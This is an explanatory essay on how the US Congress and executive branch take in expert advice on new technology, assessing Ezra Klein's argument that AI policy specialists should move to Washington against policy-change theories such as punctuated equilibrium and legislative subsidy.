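# How Washington responds to new technology, and how small groups of experts gain influence there

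## How Congress and the executive branch take in expert advice

Congress and the president share control of United States policy on new technology. Congress writes the laws and sets the budget. The president directs the departments and agencies that turn those laws into detailed rules and enforce them. Few of the people who hold these powers have technical training, so they rely on others to explain what a technology does and which rules for it might work. Some of those advisers work for the government. Many others work outside it, as university scientists, company lobbyists, campaigners, or researchers at think tanks (private institutes that study policy).

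Washington has often left a new technology alone for years and then acted within months, using whatever ideas and advisers were already at hand. In 2023 the journalist Ezra Klein concluded from this that people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) should move to Washington and get to know those who write policy. Whether that is good advice depends partly on which officials do the reading and drafting, and when outsiders can reach them. Influencing those officials, in the sense of getting them to act differently, is much harder than reaching them, and much harder to prove.

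### An imagined bill

Suppose an engineer wants a federal law that makes AI companies report serious accidents to the Department of Commerce. Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but the engineer's first meeting will almost certainly be with a staffer, a paid employee of a member or committee.

A member's own office has a fairly standard hierarchy. The legislative correspondent answers letters from voters and is often the first to read up on an issue. A legislative assistant covers a set of subjects, takes meetings on them and advises the member how to vote. The legislative director supervises the assistants and steers the office's work on bills. The chief of staff runs the whole office and looks after the member's political interests. Orpheus and hath, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, rank these posts by influence in the same order, with the chief of staff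 at the top and interns and fellows at the bottom. A fellow is an expert on a placement of a year or two, often paid for by an outside organization. Orpheus, who worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023, mostly with assistants and correspondents. The ranking is loose, since an office that trusts its intern on a technical subject may do what the intern suggests.

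Experts seeking influence in Congress are usually better off knowing committee staff than staff in a member's own office. Congress divides subjects among its committees, and a bill normally has to pass through the one with authority over its subject, the committee of jurisdiction. Committee staffers handle a few subjects for a chair who can give a bill a hearing or ignore it, while an assistant in a member's office covers many subjects for one of 535 voting members. *The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide, says that a job with a committee generally carries more weight than one in a member's own office, the Senate more than the House, and the majority party more than the minority. This rule of thumb is based on practitioners' judgment rather than measurement, but it follows from who controls the agenda.

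A staffer who likes the engineer's idea may then ask for draft legislation. Many of the staffers Orpheus met did, and Orpheus later regretted having none to hand over. Congress employs its own lawyers to put proposals into legal form, but someone must first decide what counts as a "serious accident" and which companies must report one. Technical knowledge is probably most useful at this stage, and companies know it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *I Want My OTA* (2026), describes lobbyists for AI companies carrying their own draft bills around Capitol Hill.

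Drafters also need to know what existing law covers. Booth's *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* gives the example of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to explain why they turned down an applicant. The act never mentions AI, but Booth reads it as effectively barring lenders from basing such decisions on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, because its results are so hard to explain.

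The committee chair then decides whether to hold a hearing. The majority's staff choose most of the witnesses and the minority's staff choose the rest, so an expert who hopes to testify needs someone on one of those staffs to think of them. Such invitations are rarer than they used to be. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit, found in a 2019 study for Congress that the number of hearings fell by 63% between the 1979–80 Congress and the 2015–16 Congress.

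The committee then meets to amend the bill and vote on it, in a session called a markup. Experts can still supply a member with an amendment, or warn that another amendment would make the bill's definition unworkable. Most bills never win committee approval, but in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved one that would write the federal government's AI testing center into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

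After a bill clears committee in the House, the majority party's leaders decide whether it gets time on the floor, where a simple majority can pass it. Senate rules let senators hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end it. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so the engineer's bill needs support from both parties. A specialist whom only one party trusts may therefore be able to get a bill through a House committee but no further.

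Even a popular bill can wait years for floor time, so sponsors often try to attach theirs to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact on schedule. They usually choose the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The engineer now has to persuade different people, chiefly the leaders and staff of the armed services committees, who may know nothing about AI accidents and are settling hundreds of other provisions at the same time. It helps to have a short summary, finished text, and a member who cares enough to insist on including it. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president signs or vetoes it.

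The Congressional Research Service cautions in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that many bills do not follow the textbook sequence at all.

### Routes into the executive branch

The engineer may not need a new law. If an existing one gives an agency enough power, the president can tell the agency to use it. The quickest way to do this is an executive order, a written instruction from the president to the departments. Twelve days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush signed one to freeze the assets of terrorist organizations. An order cannot override a statute, and the next president can cancel it.

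No law requires the White House to publish a draft order or ask anyone's opinion of it. Outsiders therefore have no formal way to comment, and their influence depends largely on whether the drafters already know them or have read their work. Klein's advice fits this route better than the others. The Executive Office of the President is also small, with about 2,000 people, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, out of roughly three million in the executive branch.

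The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is part of the Executive Office of the President. Its staff advise the president and coordinate the agencies' work on science. They cannot regulate anyone and do not control the agencies' research money, but they can call the agencies together and set an agenda, as they have done on managing and evaluating the risks of AI. Presidents since 1990 have also had a council of advisers on science and technology, whose members come mostly from universities and companies.

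Agencies have more public ways of taking advice. An agency that is still undecided can publish a request for information, sometimes called a "request for comment", which anyone may answer. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published one on AI accountability in 2023. Orpheus helped write the Center for AI Safety's reply, which ran to more than 20 pages, and later thought it was much too long. The reply also gave Orpheus a reason to email congressional staff.

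A proposed rule is more serious because the final version binds companies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish its proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. If it ignores a strong objection, opponents can ask a court to strike the rule down. A careful comment from someone with no connections in Washington can therefore carry legal weight that an informal meeting does not. Agencies also have less room than they once had to stretch old laws to cover new technology. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Because the exact wording of a statute now matters more, the people who help Congress write it have more influence.

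Advisory committees let officials hear from a standing group of outsiders. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a fair balance of viewpoints and, in most cases, open meetings. Officials choose the members and can disregard their recommendations.

The government can also bring experts in temporarily. Agencies may borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, generally for up to two years at a time, and may take on "special government employees" for up to 130 days in a year. These arrangements avoid much of the ordinary hiring process, which is slow and hard for newcomers to follow. Experts inside an agency can also write the first draft of a memo, while those outside have to wait for a chance to comment on a later draft.

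### Congress's own advisers

Congress also gets expert advice from agencies that work for it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, works only for members and committees. Its analysts write reports, brief staff and answer questions in confidence, and its rules require them to be nonpartisan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs and also helps committees directly. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025) reports that GAO gave technical help more than 1,100 times in 2024, such as reviewing draft bills and preparing questions for hearing witnesses. Congress can also commission studies from the National Academies, nonprofit bodies of scientists, engineers and doctors that grew out of an academy it chartered in 1863.

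All of this advice has to go through staff who have time to read it. The National Academy of Public Administration's study found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and that members' offices were spending more of their fixed budgets on a rising volume of mail from voters. These figures are old and don't measure what staff know, but they help explain why a staffer might welcome an engineer who offers to explain AI for free.

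### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, congressional committees voted on large scientific programs with little technical help except from the agencies that ran them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees were relying on the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. The office operated for a little over two decades.

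A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs, the board or the director could request a study. OTA's staff, which Congress capped at 143 during the office's last decade, then hired contractors and put together panels of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The report set out options and their likely consequences but made no recommendation. In *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the Congressional Research Service counted about 750 OTA publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

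The office did not have both parties' trust at first. By 1977 its first director had resigned and the board's senior Republican had quit, amid charges that Senator Edward Kennedy was taking over the office. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), credits the recovery to board members no longer choosing staff and panels, and to John Gibbons, director from 1979, keeping out of party fights. Still, in 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defense plan, and OTA refused. That year the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused it of political bias over missile defense.

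Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 after promising to shrink government, and they ended OTA's funding. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said OTA had "good, solid professionals" but that CRS and GAO could do the same work. Other critics said its studies, which could take 18 months or more, arrived after the votes they were meant to inform. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save a smaller version of OTA by moving it into CRS. Senate appropriators objected that the merger would harm CRS, and the plan failed.

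Duplication is the weakest of these explanations, because GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published only 16 by April 2020. The Federation of American Scientists offers a better explanation, which is that too few members had ever used the office. OTA served committees, mainly their chairs, so most members lost little when it closed. The Federation campaigns for a revival, so it has a reason to blame a problem that a better design could fix. Still, the closure suggests that trust is not enough to protect an advisory office, since many members respected OTA by 1995 but too few needed it.

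GAO has since become the main replacement. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. In June 2025 House appropriators, who write the first version of GAO's budget, backed a proposal to cut that budget by 49%. The agency's head said the cut would end all its technical help to Congress.

Attempts to bring OTA back have failed for years. The *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) went to the House Administration Committee in February 2022 and stopped there, according to LegiScan. Four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced another bill on October 29, 2026. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology, let it borrow scientists and engineers for up to a year, and require it to answer members' questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint about speed.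 *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) noted that only about two months remained on the congressional calendar. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by appointing a board and providing funding. The House voted $6 million for that in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. In 2025, 34 representatives asked for the same sum, which is a little over a quarter of OTA's last full budget without adjusting for inflation. The 2026 bill does not specify any funding.

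## The argument that AI policy specialists should move to Washington

In July 2023 Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who had lived in Washington for 14 years, gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that might do a lot of good. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked mainly how governments might regulate AI, but Klein kept complaining about the people who feared AI most. He said they would tell him it might kill everyone, yet they had never heard of Ted Lieu, a congressman active on AI, or read the speech in which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set out his plans for AI legislation.

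Klein thought many AI governance specialists, who work on the laws, rules and institutions for AI, lived in the wrong city. He thought the same of many engineers at AI companies who might have become specialists. His case for moving to Washington depends on four claims, about timing, trust, small numbers and presence, though he did not use those labels.

### Klein's four claims

The timing claim is that policy changes in bursts, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium, so specialists must prepare before a burst begins. Klein expected Congress to do little about AI until a system caused some obvious harm, such as a death, an infrastructure failure or a huge online scam. Nervous members would then start to legislate, using whatever proposals were available. He wanted "ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer", so specialists needed to publish detailed proposals early and let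 critics attack them.

The trust claim is that officials under pressure use ideas from sources they already know and trust. Klein used this to explain why think tanks publish so many reports that hardly anyone reads. A report with seven readers may be a success if five of them are the congressional staffers working on the issue. He also understood that *Jump-Starting America*, a book by Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, had been important to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. He gave no evidence for this, and establishing it would require early drafts of the bill or accounts from its drafters.

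Part of the argument is that a few people decide each issue. Most members of Congress follow a few colleagues who have studied the subject, and on any issue, Klein said, "it's like seven people end up mattering". He had seen a key policy come about because the person in charge of a subcommittee had known a particular analyst for years. A small organization can therefore reach everyone it needs to if it can work out who they are and whom they listen to.

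Klein argued that building these relationships requires working in Washington. His example was Coin Center, a cryptocurrency group of perhaps a dozen people. Because the group was already there, it started getting calls when Congress began fighting over crypto. People worried about AI had mostly stayed around San Francisco, and he suspected they found it more fun. He said that people who would devote their lives to the problem but wouldn't live in Washington for it are "not that afraid" of it.

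His conclusion was milder than that. He thought too many worried people were helping to build AI and too few were setting up policy groups. He did not want everyone to leave the AI companies, and he accepted that people could also shape policy in Brussels or in some state capitals.

Even if all four claims are true, they do not show that any particular person should move. That also depends on whether one more specialist would achieve more in Washington than elsewhere, and the small-numbers claim gives some reason to doubt that they would. If a dozen people can reach the seven who matter, the two-hundredth specialist to arrive may have little to add. AI companies can reach the same seven, and Klein worried that policymakers relied too heavily on company leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His claims make a good case for a few strong teams in Washington,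 but a weaker one for a mass move.

### The wrong think tank

To show that some people were already doing this work and that it paid off, Klein cited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, where he said Schumer had announced his AI framework. Schumer had actually spoken at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a different think tank, and Wiblin corrected the mistake in a note added to the recording.

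The mistake matters because Klein used CSET as an example of a fairly small group with influence. CSIS was founded in 1962 and is one of the best-known think tanks in Washington. Its chair, Tom Pritzker, told the audience that Schumer chose it because it was a bipartisan national security think tank (CSIS transcript, 2023). That gives the claim about trust a little support, since reputation seems to have mattered, but hosts tend to say such things when introducing a guest. Hosting the speech is evidence that CSIS had access to Schumer, but not that it influenced what he said.

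Klein also urged his listeners to get their best speakers into Schumer's planned AI forums. That was reasonable advice, but according to Axios (2023), Schumer said that committee chairs would still have to propose the bills. An expert who impressed senators at a forum would then need to win over the committee with jurisdiction.

### The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities

Klein's better example was the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank that works on federal spending and programs for the poor. He called it one of the most effective nonprofits anywhere and guessed that it had at most 200 staff. Its 2022 tax return lists 228 employees, according to Civic Intelligence's *Center on Budget and Policy Priorities*, but that counts everyone employed at any point in the year, so his guess may have been close. The Center is still expensive to run. It spent $48.6 million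 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Center On Budget And Policy Priorities*.

The Center was much smaller when it first made a difference. Kahn's *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities* traces it to a three-person project that Robert Greenstein started in early 1981, just after leaving his job as head of the federal food programs. President Reagan's budget director had circulated a list of planned cuts. Greenstein contacted Bob Dole, a Republican senator he knew from his government job, and Dole asked for one- or two-page analyses of the worst cuts by the next day. Dole took them to the budget director and, as Greenstein remembers it, got half of the listed food stamp cuts removed. The Center opened later that year, and a decade later it still had only 12 to 15 staff.

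This is Greenstein's own account, given more than 30 years later for a study that a grantmaking organization published. If it is accurate, it fits Klein's claims very well, because it involves one senator, one trusted expert and a one-day deadline. But Greenstein had earned Bob Dole's trust by running a federal agency. An engineer who moves to Washington from an AI company will not arrive with that kind of trust from a senator, and may need years to earn it.

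The same history shows that working in Washington is not enough. In 1981 many anti-poverty groups had good relationships with the committees that wrote the programs they cared about. Reagan got around those committees through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending and tax changes by simple majority. Few of the groups knew how to lobby in that process. The Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, both in Washington, mostly produced long studies of policies already in force. Kahn argues that the new Center stood out because it understood the budget process. Its founders also wanted it to respond to proposals before Congress voted on them.

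Even so, Congress passed very large cuts to poverty programs in 1981. In July 2025 it used reconciliation again to cut federal spending on food stamps by $187 billion through 2034, or about 20%. This was the largest cut in the program's history, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *By the Numbers*. In *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21* (2025), the Congressional Research Service also expects the law to reduce some households' monthly benefits. The Center had spent 44 years building relationships, and the cuts might have been deeper without it, but it could not stop a majority that needed no votes from the other party.

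### If AI moves faster than government

Wiblin's main objection was that AI might quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a scenario called a fast takeoff. Congress would have no time to act, so the important decisions would be made inside the AI companies. On that view, a worried engineer should stay at the company and try to influence its leaders.

Klein largely accepted the first part. He told 80,000 Hours that in a very fast takeoff, policy would fall so far behind that there would be little to do but hope. He thought slower progress was more likely, though he said he did not trust any of his views about the speed.

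He had a better answer to the second part. People at AI companies had admitted to him that they could not stop the race they were in, and investors and parent companies increasingly limited what they could do. He doubted that Altman would last long in the job if he announced that OpenAI had gone too far. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The dispute was not simply about safety, but it suggests that even a board may struggle to change an AI company's direction, and a typical safety researcher has far less power than a board. This weakens the case for staying at a company, but it does not show that Washington would do better in a fast takeoff.

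The choice therefore depends heavily on how much time is left before the decisive events. *The US AI policy landscape* estimates that a strong congressional staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Starting at the bottom of a Senate office could be a very good plan for someone who expects those events in five or ten years, but someone who expects them within a year has little reason to do it. The guide also says that people tend to overestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

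Government can also help people who stay at the companies. Thanks to people who worked on policy, California now has SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law gives employees at companies developing the most advanced AI more legal protection when they report something dangerous.

Even without a fast takeoff, AI may improve faster than Congress can write rules for it. Klein said his career had taught him that policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress. His solution was to build institutions first. If the government employed, say, 300 excellent AI experts, it could assign them to whatever danger appeared. He also liked the idea of making AI companies liable for harms they could reasonably have predicted. Courts would decide what was reasonable in each case, so Congress would not have to update the law for every new model. He had less faith in mandatory audits,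 because he doubted that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them and worried that a pass would give people unjustified reassurance.

Building institutions early is probably the best available answer, but Congress would have to pay for those 300 experts before anything had gone wrong, which by Klein's own account is when it is least likely to act.

### When attention blocks action

Klein's prediction that a crisis will lead to legislation is also hard to reconcile with other things he said. He had often seen apparent agreement on a problem followed by years of inaction. Attention can even make action less likely, because it is harder to pass anything once an issue becomes heated and polarized. He gave climate change and immigration as examples. He thought a strong AI law would be more likely to come from a special committee working without much publicity.

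Not every disaster leads to a law. Klein pointed to gun control, where deaths a few at a time have not been enough to produce one. He also expected the response to depend on the kind of harm. If an AI failure left Houston without power for three days, Congress might regulate AI in critical infrastructure, but it would not nationalize the AI industry. A specialist who had spent years preparing rules on biological weapons might have little to offer in that debate.

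These remarks are compatible with the timing claim if specialists do most of their work before the crisis. They could agree on a text with staff from both parties while few people are paying attention, then use the crisis to get it a vote. This is probably the most defensible version of Klein's advice, but it is much harder to follow because specialists have to guess which problem will come up and keep both parties interested until it does.

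### People who should not go

Klein treated reluctance to move as a sign that people were not very afraid, or were enjoying San Francisco too much. But some people would be bad at the job. Congressional staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, for low starting pay. *The US AI policy landscape* warns that people poorly suited to policy work often burn out.

If officials rely on a few trusted sources, a specialist who exaggerates a risk or lectures a staffer can also make it harder for the next specialist to get a meeting. The harm is greater if the small-numbers claim is right, because annoying even one of seven key people would be a serious loss.

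Klein did not answer this objection, but he had seen good ideas begin as posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, and later turn up in policy proposals. Some people can therefore contribute from elsewhere, as long as someone in Washington turns their ideas into something a staffer can use. This means the argument for moving to Washington applies only to people who deal with officials.

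### Brussels and the state capitals

Klein thought Europe could worry more about AI's harms because it did not expect to dominate the industry. Since the leading companies were in the United States and China, he expected decisions there to matter more. He mentioned state capitals only in passing, and later events have weakened this part of his argument.

Besides protecting whistleblowers, SB 53 requires large AI developers to report safety incidents and publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. New York soon followed with the RAISE Act, which also requires greater transparency. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, states can move faster than Congress because one party often controls the whole legislature, and because state staffs are smaller and have less technical expertise, so one capable person can make a big difference. Large companies may also follow a big state's rules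 nationwide.

According to the guide, federal work still usually has the greater potential impact. One reason is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and that December the president issued an order to weaken such laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. Specialists in Sacramento therefore need allies in Washington, where some of the most useful work may be defending the laws California has already passed.

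In 1990, a consultant reported that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' national work was unmatched but its work on state taxes had much less effect. The Center hired Iris Lav as its new director for state policy, and she concluded that analyzing individual states from Washington made no sense. The Center then helped build a network of local policy centers, and supporting them grew to about half of its work, according to Kahn. This is good evidence for working near whoever is making the decision, which will not always mean Washington.

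### What has changed since 2023

Klein's main factual premise, that people worried about AI were not building institutions in Washington, is out of date. *The US AI policy landscape*, which covers events up to January 2026, describes a field that keeps gaining new institutions but is still small and short of people with both technical and policy skills. The guide is meant to recruit people, which is a reason to emphasize the shortage. Still, someone arriving now has to work out what existing groups are failing to do, which was much easier in 2023.

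The people in power have also changed. Klein called Schumer's speech the most important statement on AI policy at the time because Schumer led the Senate. Republicans took over the Senate and the White House in January 2025. A specialist who got to know only Schumer's and President Biden's staff in 2023 would have lost much of the benefit. Relationships with civil servants and with both parties are safer, but they take longer to build.

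Klein was also not yet convinced that the next AI models would be a big advance. They were, and progress since then has been very fast. This makes preparation more urgent, but it also makes policy more likely to arrive too late. The government has at least begun to build the technical capacity he wanted. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

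Advice to people considering a move has become more specific. Klein imagined specialists setting up research groups and getting to know officials. *The US AI policy landscape* suggests that people early in their careers first consider ordinary policy jobs, including congressional internships that mostly involve answering phones. Contacts and a sense of how policy works may help them more than an AI job that offers neither. The paper is also more cautious about think tanks, describing their influence as sporadic and hard to predict. It quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, who said that if think tanks were judged by whether their policies were implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time". The paper recommends state government for people who cannot or do not want to move to Washington.

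### What would count as evidence

The timing claim would be stronger if laws passed soon after a crisis contained proposals that specialists had already published, and weaker if Congress mostly dealt with AI through routine must-pass bills in years without a crisis. A fair test must also count the proposals that were ready when a crisis came but were not adopted.

Trust is harder to study, because officials tend to trust people who already agree with them. Ideally, researchers would give similar officials the same proposal from familiar and unfamiliar sources and compare their responses. The claim would look weak if officials often adopted good ideas from strangers, or if they dropped trusted advisers as soon as party leaders or donors objected.

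Researchers could test the small-numbers claim by asking the people who negotiated a law how many of them really decided what went into it. It would also help to know how many small organizations tried to influence Congress and failed, since Klein chose the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and Coin Center for their success. If most groups of a dozen people achieve nothing, a new one may still be worth funding, but it would probably fail.

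Testing the presence claim requires comparing specialists in Washington with similar ones elsewhere, or the same people before and after they moved. The comparison would have to show that officials did something they would not otherwise have done. Counting meetings would not be enough, since people in Washington will almost certainly have more of them. A specialist in California who regularly got text into federal bills by email and video call would be good evidence against the claim.

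## Theories of how policy changes and how experts influence it

Ezra Klein took his claim about timing from political science, where researchers have long argued over why governments ignore a subject for years and then suddenly act on it. They have also argued over what experts contribute when that happens. Under most of their theories, specialists have a reason to prepare early, but the theories conflict on whom a small group should get to know and whether the group can change anyone's mind.

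### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it was dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, used this reversal to introduce the theory that became punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. They studied eight issues over the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, and found long periods of slow change broken by short bursts.

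Baumgartner and Jones attribute this to limited attention. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving most of them to small communities of specialists, such as agency officials, committee staff and the affected companies. Congress as a whole and the president can deal with only a few at a time. When one interest dominates such a community and the public accepts a flattering image of its work, Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly. Its members bargain over small changes and resist large ones. If the image turns bad, as it did for nuclear power, politicians who had stayed away take an interest. News coverage then leads to hearings, which lead to more coverage.

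*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all increased together while riots spread through American cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention then faded and the specialists took over again. The researchers could not tell which of the three increases had caused the others.

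They also looked at yearly changes in 60 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If officials had adjusted spending smoothly as circumstances changed, the changes should have formed something like a bell curve. Instead, there were more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would have, and fewer in between. Other researchers found the same pattern in Texas school districts, Denmark and France. Laws and budgets also changed more abruptly than hearings or news coverage did, probably because getting Congress to discuss a problem is much easier than getting it to pass a law.

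This is good evidence that policy changes in bursts, but it is much less useful for predicting them, which is the theory's main weakness. The spending figures do not show which issue will be next, and Baumgartner and colleagues thought it might be impossible to trace the causes of every budget change. They compared policy to a pile of sand, where one more grain can start a landslide, so a burst does not need a crisis.

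A small expert group that belongs to the community around an issue can expect to win minor adjustments in quiet years, but during a burst, newcomers often overwhelm the people who used to run the issue. This is a problem for the small-numbers claim, because the seven people a specialist spent years getting to know may be in charge only until the issue becomes important. The group also needs contacts among party leaders' staff, and perhaps in the states, since a campaign that fails in one place can succeed in another. But a wider fight can also go badly. After immigrant rights groups in Europe won cases in national courts, their opponents weakened those victories through the European Union.

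### Multiple streams

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives proposals a larger role. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon wanted to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in different ways. He described three largely separate "streams": problems that get officials' attention, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three.

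For the engineer who wants AI companies to report accidents, the problem might be a serious accident, the proposal might be a bill that is already drafted, and the politics might be a committee chair who has just promised to get tough on AI companies. If any of the three is missing, the reporting requirement probably won't become law.

Kingdon built on an earlier account of organizations as "garbage cans", in which people have favorite solutions and wait for a chance to use them. *Garbage Can*, a set of University of Utah course notes, quotes that account's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". One useful lesson for policy experts is that they don't have to guess which crisis will come if their proposal suits several. Accident reporting, for instance, would be relevant after almost any serious AI failure.

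Proposals also take time to become acceptable. Kingdon described ideas floating in a "policy primeval soup", where specialists criticize and combine them until other people get used to them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast this slow process with how quickly an issue can reach the agenda in the United States. A group that starts writing its proposal when the window opens will probably be too late. The circle of specialists behind the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, had a plan ready.

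The theory is hard to test because researchers usually recognize a window only after a law has passed. When nothing passes, they can say either that there was no window or that nobody used it. Cairney and Zahariadis think that most windows close before anyone can use them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that even after a government adopts a policy, there is often a gap between the policy and its results.

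### Epistemic communities

In the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that experts have the most influence when officials do not understand a problem and so may not know which policy they want. He wanted to explain why governments cooperate on technical problems such as the thinning of the ozone layer. He argued that officials turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise in the subject.

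To be an epistemic community, a group of experts must share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a set of policy goals. Economists as a whole would not qualify, but a school of economists working toward particular reforms might. Members of an interest group can share goals without sharing an understanding of causes. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, a test many advocacy groups would fail.

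The process usually starts when a crisis or a failed policy shows officials that their usual methods do not work. Uncertain what to do, they ask experts what is happening and what different responses would do. The answers may change what officials think is in their own interest. If members of the community then get jobs in agencies or seats on advisory bodies, their views can last long after the crisis. Haas did not think these communities had to be large, and the ones in his special issue had relatively few members.

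This is the most encouraging theory for a small expert group, because knowledge can make up for a lack of money or votes. It also explains how the trust claim could work, though through professional reputation more than personal friendship. But Haas cautioned that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts divide into camps, politics tends to decide the issue. Officials may also consult experts to justify something they already want to do, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Earlier studies of American policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and did not last.

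AI specialists do not clearly form one epistemic community. Many agree that companies should test advanced models, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it. A senator who hears opposite forecasts from two famous researchers can reasonably side with the one whose policies suit the senator's party. Specialists may therefore have more influence on narrow questions where they agree, such as how to test a model for a particular dangerous ability.

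Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often in single cases. Such studies provide little evidence of how often similar groups fail.

### Legislative subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their aim is to change votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mainly try to help their allies do more.

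"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the fact that a legislator's office cares about many issues and has too little time for any of them. A lobbyist specializes in one or two, so can offer the office research, draft amendments, speeches and news about what other members are planning. This help lets the office get more done without changing the legislator's opinions. Because the lobbyist and the legislator want the same result, the lobbyist has little reason to mislead the office and the legislator does not need a bribe.

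Suppose an office has 100 staff hours in a month and spends 10 of them on AI. A specialist then gives it 10 hours of free work on AI. In the simplest version of Hall and Deardorff's model, the office divides the 110 hours in the same proportions as before, so AI gets 11 hours and everything else gets 99. The specialist's 10 hours add only one hour of work on AI, because the staff move nine of their own hours to other subjects. With the same help, an office that already spent 60 hours on AI would add six. The gain per hour of help equals the share of its time that the office already gives to the issue. In the model, lobbyists therefore gain most by concentrating on their strongest allies.

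An office shifts less of its own time to other issues if its staff have to work alongside the specialist, for example to negotiate an amendment. If the office in the example keeps putting in its own 10 hours, all 10 of the specialist's hours add to its work on AI. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, and think it describes lobbying more realistically. A report that a staffer can paste into a speech may therefore do less for its author's cause than a smaller amount of help on a bill the staffer is already writing.

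The model also implies that specialists should choose allies who can get things done, such as the leaders of the committee with jurisdiction. They should avoid opponents and seldom help undecided members, who might waste the help. Groups without campaign money can still do well, because good research is valuable to an ally. Hall and Deardorff name the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities among the groups that get considerable access this way. But companies can afford to provide far more free labor, so the AI industry's allies are likely to get more help than a nonprofit's.

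In Hall and Deardorff's theory, persuasion is worth trying only when a legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. The three conditions seldom hold at once. Other researchers have since found that lobbyists approach legislators in the middle as well as allies, so Hall and Deardorff may have underestimated how often persuasion is worth trying. They also built the theory partly to explain patterns that researchers already knew about, so explaining those patterns is weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would be.

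The same kind of help can matter after a law passes. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists also subsidize legislators who challenge agencies' decisions, which is difficult work that most members have little reason to do. A specialist who helped write an AI law could help its sponsor notice if the Commerce Department carried it out badly.

### The Collingridge dilemma
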